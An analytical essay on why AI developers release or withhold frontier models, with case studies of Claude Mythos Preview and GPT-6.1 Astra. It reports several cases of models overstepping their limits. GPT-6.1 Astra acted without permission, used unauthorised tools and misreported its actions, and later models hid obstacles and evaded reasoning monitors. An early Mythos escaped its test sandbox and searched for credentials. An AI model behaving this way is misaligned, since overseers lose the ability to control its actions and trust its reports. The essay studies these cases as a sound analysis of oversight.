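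A company can gain from free models if it makes its money from something else, as Meta does from advertising. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that publishing models didn't undercut its revenue, as it would a closed provider's, because Meta's business wasn't selling access to them. Releasing the models could still reduce closed providers' revenue. If customers can run a nearly equivalent model for the cost of the hardware, OpenAI can charge them only for the difference in quality and convenience. Google and NVIDIA had a similar interest in 2019, when they helped people train large models on Google's and NVIDIA's processors.

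A developer that is behind also gives up less by publishing, because it would have sold fewer subscriptions anyway. In return, outside engineers build tools for its models and users become familiar with them. It can keep some control through the licence. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected hardly anyone except Meta's largest competitors.

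Critics call some of this "open washing", because companies claim the moral credit for open source while keeping their training data and other components private. Foster takes the criticism seriously but argues that even partial openness can reduce other firms' costs and help them learn the technology. The main consequence for release decisions is that not all developers have the payoffs in the table, since a company that profits when its rivals' prices fall has an extra reason to release.

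Bostrom analysed openness more generally in a 2017 paper, before anyone sold access to a large language model. He thought its short-term effects would be mostly good, since more people could use and improve the technology. He was more worried about the long term, because openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities helps followers keep up with the leader. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months making its system safe and still be first, but one with a two-month lead can't. In a close enough race, the winner might be whoever skipped every precaution that took time or limited performance.

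But Bostrom considered openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals beneficial in both the short and the long term. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. His worry about close races applies most directly to open weights, which give trailing developers a working model and not just a description of one.

### Reasons to keep a strong model inside

Competition can also make a developer keep a model to itself. One reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 training the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on the examples. In a small comparison by the researchers themselves, testers preferred the resulting model, Alpaca, about as often as the OpenAI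 model.

Alpaca did not match that model at everything, and the researchers needed Meta's expensive base model to start from. A student model learns mainly what its teacher model demonstrates when answering people's questions. Still, a developer that sells its best model is also selling training material to its competitors. OpenAI responded in September 2024 by showing users of its new reasoning model, o1, a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

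Computing power is another constraint, because a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) guessed that a model able to do AI research could turn $100,000 of computing into work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Anthropic's computing costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so $100,000 of computing corresponded to about $180,000 of revenue. On these figures, computing would be worth more than five times as much when used for research as when used to serve customers.

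This comparison is very rough. Anthropic's computing bill includes training, so the chips that serve customers earn more than the ratio suggests, and the researcher was guessing about a model that didn't exist yet. Avoiding salaries also doesn't bring in cash to pay Google and Amazon. But if the guess is even half right, a developer with enough cash would have a strong reason to move chips from customers to its own research.

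The research may be worth even more if rivals don't have the same help. Suppose a model makes AI research 50% faster. A developer that keeps the model to itself for a year does 18 months of work while its rival does 12, so it gains six months on the rival. If it sells the model and the rival uses it too, both do 18 months of work and the developer gains only the revenue.

Adding this advantage can reverse the outcome of the release game. Suppose using the model internally is worth an extra 2 to any developer that withholds it. A developer then gets 5 from withholding and 4 from releasing if its rival withholds, or 3 from withholding and 2 from releasing if its rival releases. Each developer now does better by withholding, whatever its rival does. The public would see two developers holding back their models, while both used those models internally to race as fast as they could.

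### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in August and September 2025, before the withholding decisions of 2026. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven through publications on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through workshops at the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from other participants. Seven worked at a frontier company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), and four others had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

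Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewers asked participants to imagine AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research, and to say whether organisations would release these systems or keep them internal, and what the organisations would use them for. Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Field and colleagues report two counts. In their summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In their detailed breakdown, 20 participants addressed the question clearly. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The 17 may include people who expected only a gradual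 or partial shift, so the ten is a safer measure of how many expected companies to keep such models from the public.

Field and colleagues also counted the interviews in which each reason came up:

| Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Security, or preventing the ability from spreading | 6 |
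| **For releasing it** | |
| Financial pressure | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |
| Business model and culture | 6 |
| Value of specialised uses outside the company | 4 |
| Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

The table counts interviews, so a person who saw both sides appears in both halves. Competition also appears in both, because the 12 interviews at the top concern the danger of giving rivals a useful tool, while financial pressure includes the belief that no developer can afford to withhold what its competitors are selling. A start-up founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because companies had to show investors growing revenue and "holding a model back is expensive". A researcher at a frontier company expected the government to step in if a company kept such a model to itself, and predicted "the FBI would raid them".

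The same researcher thought that companies would gain more by trading with the rest of the world than by trying to automate every field themselves, because they know little about most fields besides AI. A PhD student said a company could do both by training a large model, keeping it private, and distilling it into cheaper models for customers. Selling the large model itself would be uneconomical and would let others distil it. Meta had already done something like this with Llama 4 Behemoth.

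The sample was neither random nor large, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about self-improving AI probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the answers for the detailed breakdown. The counts are therefore better evidence of which reasons seem plausible to informed people than of how common each opinion is in the field.

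Events since then partly support the ten who predicted internal use, though perhaps not for the reason they gave most often. More than two dozen sources told Mills in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources talked mainly about models that staff couldn't reliably control, not about rivals. But a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons also gets the competitive advantage, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive mattered more.

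### Publishing results without the model

Developers that keep a model private often still want people to know what it can do. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The company had expanded such evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for its models. It was working to release the model but gave no date.

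Experts have checked these manuscripts unevenly. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without a Lean proof may contain serious errors.

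A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

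Anthropic's most striking result has passed a much stricter check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an internal version of Claude on the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself.

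The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. Mathematicians will need longer to understand the proof than to check it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

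Developers have several reasons to publish such results before, or instead of, the model. An important one is priority, because mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever is first. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution, and they alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied to Scientific American (2026) that the company had used their prompt or proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had his own 900-page draft, written without AI. Masullo had shown it to colleagues months earlier but hadn't finished writing it.

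A developer can claim priority for a result while keeping the result private. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Caution about an unchecked proof is reasonable, but for now outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim.

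A developer can also use a withheld model's results to persuade investors that its next product will be better. The Riemann announcement came one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation that it was meant to lift the share price, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he had found the proof late the previous Sunday and asked Dario Amodei about announcing it. To raise the offer price, Anthropic would have needed to announce the proof before the sale, so the dates count somewhat against the cynical explanation, although good news could still support the share price afterwards.

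Publicity can also distort a company's claims about its results. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician who examined an earlier OpenAI result in algebra, told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians had tried to credit previous work properly, but that its "big PR machine" wanted to sound as impressive as possible. OpenAI replied it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and planned small updates to the paper.

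Published results probably help with recruitment too. Bostrom observed in 2017 that many AI researchers want to publish, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire them. A company with an unreleased model can also offer mathematicians the chance to use it before anyone outside the company can. But such a company can also put mathematicians off. Infobae reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of the 722 manuscripts a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

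Finally, a developer may want to warn people. Anthropic published a long model card for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict text. Critics suspect, however, that some claims of danger are marketing. Some people took the Riemann proof as a warning, whether or not Anthropic meant it as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

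A useful warning would include the model's failures, because outsiders need them to judge its limits. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model did not solve. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group on mathematics and AI had also urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, and to avoid using those results as marketing. OpenAI did publish estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted. With a released model, customers can look for the failures themselves. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra with several new results in September, and mathematicians with access to Astra can try it on their own problems.

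Competitors also read these announcements. A rival that learns what an unreleased model has achieved knows that the goal is achievable and may spend more to match it. A developer can therefore intensify competition without releasing anything. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's. They had already started before OpenAI's announcement, but it gave them a good reason to go further than OpenAI had.

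## The case for withholding as a routine option

Competition explains why developers release their models, but not whether they should. People who want developers to withhold models more often can argue from four premises:

1. Nobody can undo some of the harms that a release causes.
2. Tests before the release can't rule those harms out.
3. Waiting buys something definite, such as repairs to vulnerable software or better safeguards.
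4. Developers will wait only if waiting is ordinary, because a rare refusal is costly and looks like failure or publicity.

If all four are true, "not yet" and "not at all" should be normal outcomes of a release review, and a developer should be able to choose either without first proving that the model is dangerous. This is a weaker demand than making withholding the default. A developer could consider withholding at every review and still release nineteen models out of twenty.

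### The premises and the objections to them

Most leading models are hosted services, which a developer can switch off. The first premise still applies to them, but only for harm that happens before the developer reacts. For example, someone who has spent a week using a hosted model to find flaws in a hospital's software keeps the list of flaws after the developer closes the account. If the misuse is slow and easy to spot, like a spam campaign, a hosted release is nearly reversible, and the premise gives little reason to withhold the model.

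For the second premise to hold, passing the tests only has to be weak evidence of safety in some cases. Developers don't have to wait for certainty, which would prevent them from ever releasing anything, since no test can rule out every harm from any product. One reason the evidence can be weak is that customers may use a model far more than its developer tested it. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, does something seriously wrong in one out of 10,000 tasks. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a day, about 1,000 will go wrong every day.

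The model may also behave differently in tests. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it was behaving well to pass. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said that tests of single agents can't always predict what a group of them will do. Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned in the same piece that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. So a failed test is usually better evidence than a passed one, and a developer that fixes a failure has to check for it again in situations that are new to the model.

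Critics of the third premise can object that waiting does not fix anything by itself, and that meanwhile the developer's rivals keep working and its customers go without a useful model. This is a good objection to an open-ended delay, but a weaker one if the developer can name the work to be done, who will do it and how they will know it is finished. Such work can also remain useful after a rival releases a similar model, because flaws that engineers have fixed stay fixed. If nobody can name such work, the argument for waiting fails, which also answers the worry that the second premise would justify withholding a model forever.

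The fourth premise is the least secure. Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a finished model in 2026, when doing so was still unusual, so it can't be true that developers will withhold models only when doing so is ordinary. But both companies were in unusual positions. Anthropic's model was well ahead of its competitors in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had just paused training after its agents exceeded their instructions. The premise is more plausible as a claim about frequency. If one review in fifty ends in a refusal, customers and investors will assume that something has gone badly wrong, but if one in five does, they will infer much less from each refusal.

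Airlines have a similar problem with landings. A pilot who is unhappy with an approach should abandon it and go round, but this uses extra fuel and time and can look like bad flying. Many airlines therefore promise not to punish pilots for doing it. An AI developer could likewise wait until its review is over to announce a launch date, and avoid tying staff bonuses to that date. Neither measure would stop a rival from taking its customers, so making withholding routine can reduce the embarrassment of withholding a model more easily than it can reduce the lost business.

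### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this general-purpose model's skill in cybersecurity to its ability to write and reason about code. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance.

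Anthropic described three examples in its announcement. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

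Earlier models could find flaws but could rarely turn them into working attacks. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while the new model, Mythos Preview, produced 181. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how reliably a model can reproduce known flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The Firefox result seems more relevant to the release decision, because attackers need a working exploit.

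Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners. Nine were technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, and the others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive work, such as scanning their own and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities it could disclose.

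Anthropic also said that before users could safely deploy "Mythos-class" models at scale, it needed safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce and improve these safeguards with a new Claude Opus model, which posed less risk. Security professionals would be able to apply for an exemption if the safeguards obstructed their legitimate work. Starting with a weaker model was reasonable, because a safeguard that fails there does less damage. But Anthropic didn't specify how many attacks the safeguards had to stop, so outsiders couldn't tell when it had met its condition.

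Eight weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Many partners were also using the model to write fixes and to check new software before releasing it. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

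The model found flaws faster than people could handle them, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. With roughly 50 initial partners, 10,000 flaws comes to about 200 each. A partner that can check and repair ten a week would need 20 weeks. The delay therefore had a definite benefit, as the third premise requires, but the number of flaws found overstates it. The number of fixes installed on users' machines would be a better measure, because attackers can still independently find and exploit an unpatched flaw, even if only its discoverer and the software's maintainer know about it.

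In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. On 9 June it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the restricted version for the public. It is unlikely that Anthropic built the missing safeguards in a week. More likely, it still lacked safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model's security skills only for defence, so it released a version that blocks much of that work. If so, it met the narrower condition it had set in April, to block the most dangerous outputs, without solving the harder problem of allowing only defensive use.

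Anthropic reported that the US government issued an export control directive later that month to suspend all access to both models. Export controls usually restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but this order cut off domestic customers too. Mythos 5 later became available again to a set of US organisations, which fits a concern about foreign access but doesn't prove that this was the motive. Anthropic was complying with the order and hadn't itself decided that it had released the models too early.

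Anthropic has since made selective access more permanent. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, where security teams can apply for advanced abilities and less restrictive filters. The program covers Mythos 5.1 and several public models, and Anthropic said existing Project Glasswing members would move to a tier called Specialized Access. Withholding general release began as an exception, but selective access is now a standard way for Anthropic to sell its strongest models, which is roughly what advocates of the fourth premise would want.

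### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI decided to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It had planned to launch the model in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model fell short in staying within the scope and authorisation a user had given it and in how it reported back to the user about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

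Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about which actions it had taken. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both counts, although it was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. OpenAI had claimed in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier model was itself an improvement in staying within its authorised scope.

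Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which OpenAI means giving up when a task gets difficult. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds that it lacks access to a database. A lazy agent would stop there, but a persistent one looks for another way in and may use a colleague's password that it finds in a file. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both useful and unauthorised persistence.

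Suppose an agent meets such an obstacle in 100 tasks, and the user would approve of the obvious way round it in 90 of them but not in the other 10. If the agent always presses on, it completes 90 tasks properly and oversteps its authority in 10. If it always stops, it completes none and never oversteps. If it always asks, it can complete the same 90 safely, but it interrupts the user 100 times. The best agent would ask only about the 10, but it would have to recognise them. CBS News reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the model OpenAI rejected had improved on one side of this trade-off and got worse on the other.

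False reports make overstepping more harmful. If the agent admits that it used the colleague's password, the user can change the password and check what happened, but if it claims that it had access all along, nobody knows there is anything to fix.

Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called the decision a delay, while other reporters wrote that OpenAI had scrapped or shelved the model. In practice, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 and went on to the next version. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and that a spokesperson promised more releases soon. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it would normally have wanted something new to show.

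GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out 50 days later, on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both were available that day in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the API. Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Anthropic's April prices for Mythos Preview. OpenAI offered both models to ordinary subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans, as well as businesses and universities, whereas it had released GPT-6 Astra to selected partners first.

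OpenAI had taken some precautions in between. It resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings are quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The card openly discusses this omission, one of the earlier problems, in a separate section headed "Blocker Deception".

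OpenAI seems to have reversed most of GPT-6.1's decline on scope, but it released a model that was still worse than the one before on honest reporting. The two failings may differ in severity, since leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than inventing an action. OpenAI also compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1. Without figures for all three, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

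The later results may also be less trustworthy. According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that if models become more capable and tests become easier for them to recognise, an unchanged score means that developers are losing ground. This inference is plausible but not certain, because a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it.

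OpenAI has tried to manage the trade-off through its advice to customers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear. Developers who want it to keep working can tell it to make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse later, and to state them. OpenAI recommends that the model still stop before irreversible or destructive actions. In the example of the 100 obstacles, the model would ask about those where a mistake would be permanent. It can probably judge that more easily than whether the user would approve. The advice also leaves some of the decision to each customer, who may write the instructions badly.

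### Misuse by others and misconduct by the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what other people might do with it, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself did. This difference affects who can safely use the model during the delay. A security team at Cisco is unlikely to use Mythos Preview to attack browsers, so vetting customers removes much of the danger. Vetting does little about an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the agent is as likely to harm a trustworthy customer as anyone else. This may be why OpenAI did not offer GPT-6.1 Astra to any group of partners, although a few careful testers could have helped measure the problem.

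A delay over misuse also calls for different work from a delay over conduct. Most of the repairs that would make a Mythos-class model less dangerous are to other people's software. Anthropic could have released the same model later, and it would have done less harm because attackers would have found fewer flaws to exploit. GPT-6.1 itself needed changes. Preparation by outsiders would not have made its reports honest, and OpenAI could do nearly all the work by itself. A delay over misuse may therefore depend on thousands of organisations that the developer doesn't control, while a delay over conduct can end as soon as the developer has a better model, provided its tests can detect the improvement.

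The two reasons can apply to the same model. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment, gained internet access and posted details of its method on public websites. Another early version searched running processes for login details. Anthropic found that the final version did such things less often than earlier models, but its failures could do more damage because it was more capable. Anthropic considered the risk manageable and warned partners not to leave the model unsupervised where its mistakes would be hard to reverse. The partners therefore also accepted a risk from the model's conduct, though a smaller one than the public would have faced from its misuse.

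Both cases support the first two premises, but not equally. The damage from a stockpile of unknown software flaws could be severe and widespread before anyone noticed. An overreaching agent would mostly affect one customer at a time. Baronchelli observed that OpenAI had not published enough for anyone to say how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. He compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it strange that people debated withholding it. But a carmaker knows roughly how often the brakes fail. If GPT-6.1 made one false report in a million and abandoned half as many tasks as its predecessor, some customers would reasonably have preferred it.

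Tests found GPT-6.1's faults before release. A critic could take this as evidence that testing works and that developers don't need a general habit of caution. Whether the critic is right depends on how many faults the tests missed, which nobody can count. The case at least shows that a developer can act on an unfavourable result even after choosing a launch month.

### "Too dangerous to release" as marketing

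Ever since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, people have suspected that such decisions are advertising. Six Pixels' *“Too Dangerous To Release” Is Becoming The New AI Marketing Strategy* makes the same charge about Mythos Preview. It argues that calling a model too dangerous to release signals responsibility and power, which are both valuable when every large developer wants to prove that its model is the one that matters. The blogger doesn't claim that the danger is invented, admits to lacking the technical knowledge to judge, and predicts that any withholding will be temporary because the pressure to make money will be too strong.

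That prediction was right about the timing, since Anthropic published its system card for a public version nine weeks after the announcement. The prediction was less clearly right about the cause, because Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to make such models widely available once it had safeguards.

A decision can also be good publicity and still be correct. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, called such a claim a great way to build buzz but expected that in this case the caution was warranted. So the fact that Anthropic gained attention tells us little. More useful evidence would be anything that a sincere developer is much more likely to do than one that only wants attention. Four signs meet this test fairly well:

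- The developer gives up money. An advertiser wants the attention without losing the sales, so a long delay to a product that customers would have bought is hard to explain as promotion alone.
- Outsiders test the dangerous ability or behaviour and confirm it. A developer that has exaggerated has reason to avoid this.
- The developer states conditions for release that others can check. Vague conditions let it launch whenever the publicity is best.
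- Its later conduct fits its explanation. It should do the work it said it needed time for, and should not release something with the same fault a few weeks later.

None of these is conclusive. Giving up money is weak evidence if the developer had too few chips to serve the model anyway, and a sincere developer may refuse outside tests for fear of a leak.

| Sign | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
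|---|---|---|
| Money forgone | Nine weeks of public sales, amount unknown, plus up to $100 million in credits | At most seven weeks of additional sales, with the older model still on sale |
| Outside tests | A UK government institute confirmed the ability | The announcement relied on internal tests |
| Conditions for release | Stated, but without a measurable standard | An "extremely high bar", with no published level |
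| Later conduct | More partners, many flaws found, then a restricted public version | Never released; its successor still had weaker reporting than GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic's $100 million in credits is less than 1% of its revenue in that quarter, which was about $11.6 billion. Providing the service would have cost the company less than the listed price, and some recipients could become paying customers, so the credits fit either a sincere motive or a promotional one. The public sales it gave up could have been worth much more, but nobody outside the company can estimate them well, and Anthropic would have needed spare computing power to make them.

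The outside evidence is much stronger. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the international law firm CMS, acknowledges the charge of publicity-seeking but calls it naive and dangerous to dismiss Anthropic's warnings. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by itself, but this doesn't establish what it could do against a well-defended one.

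Software maintainers provided another check, since they had repaired all three flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but reveals nothing about its contents. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the document hasn't changed. A company seeking publicity could still exaggerate how serious the flaws were, but it could not make up the details afterwards.

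The Decoder also quotes people outside Anthropic who had noticed a change in the weeks before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had suddenly gone from obviously wrong to good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts support Anthropic's claim about the trend more than its claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional. They also slightly weaken the case for withholding one model, because other tools were already helping people find flaws.

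Anthropic did much of what it had said it needed time to do. It kept extending access to defenders, and it published a first count of what partners had found well before its 90-day deadline. The least convincing part is how quickly it went from lacking safeguards on 2 June to releasing a public model on 9 June. It could have avoided this by publishing a standard that the safeguards had to meet. Overall, the evidence suggests that the decision was sincere, though it was also excellent publicity.

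GPT-6.1 Astra does worse on most of the signs. OpenAI lost a product for its conference, but it had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and GPT-6 Astra remained on sale. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong post written before the decision, GPT-6.1 already existed and OpenAI could largely train it within a week. If so, OpenAI gave up far less by dropping the model than it would have by dropping one that took a year to build. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by the two shortcomings, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

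The content of the announcement counts in OpenAI's favour, though. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. A company that wants to advertise an agent would say that it is too powerful, not that it misreports its own work, because customers are supposed to trust it with their files.

The announcement could still have improved the company's reputation for caution. Beaumont reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day, so OpenAI had something to gain from a visible act of restraint. It also would have had a great deal to lose from releasing a model that it knew to be less obedient. Because withholding the model was both cautious and in OpenAI's interest, the decision is only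 modest evidence of what the company would do when caution and self-interest conflict.

The reactions also bear on the fourth premise. Reporter.gr described the decision as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The decision immediately became part of a larger argument about slowing AI down. CBS News reported it alongside the views of the investor David Sacks, who thought the warnings were becoming a panic, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dismissed "doomsday narratives". Barez welcomed the decision and hoped people would come to welcome similar ones and stop seeing them as obstacles to progress. If postponing a flawed update were ordinary, it would attract less suspicion and less praise, and a developer seeking publicity would have less reason to do it.

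### Withholding as gatekeeping

A routine option would also be easier to abuse. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned of this when the field was still arguing about GPT-2. The institute favoured stricter norms and thought they could improve research, but it listed several ways they could go wrong. Two of these matter especially for release decisions.

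First, people with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole, suppressing research that reveals a problem with the model in the name of responsible release and escaping blame for censorship. A developer could similarly cite safety today to keep a profitable research tool from its rivals or to hide a weakness. The four signs offer some protection, because a developer with a commercial motive will find it hard to name both a danger that outsiders confirm and a condition that would end the delay.

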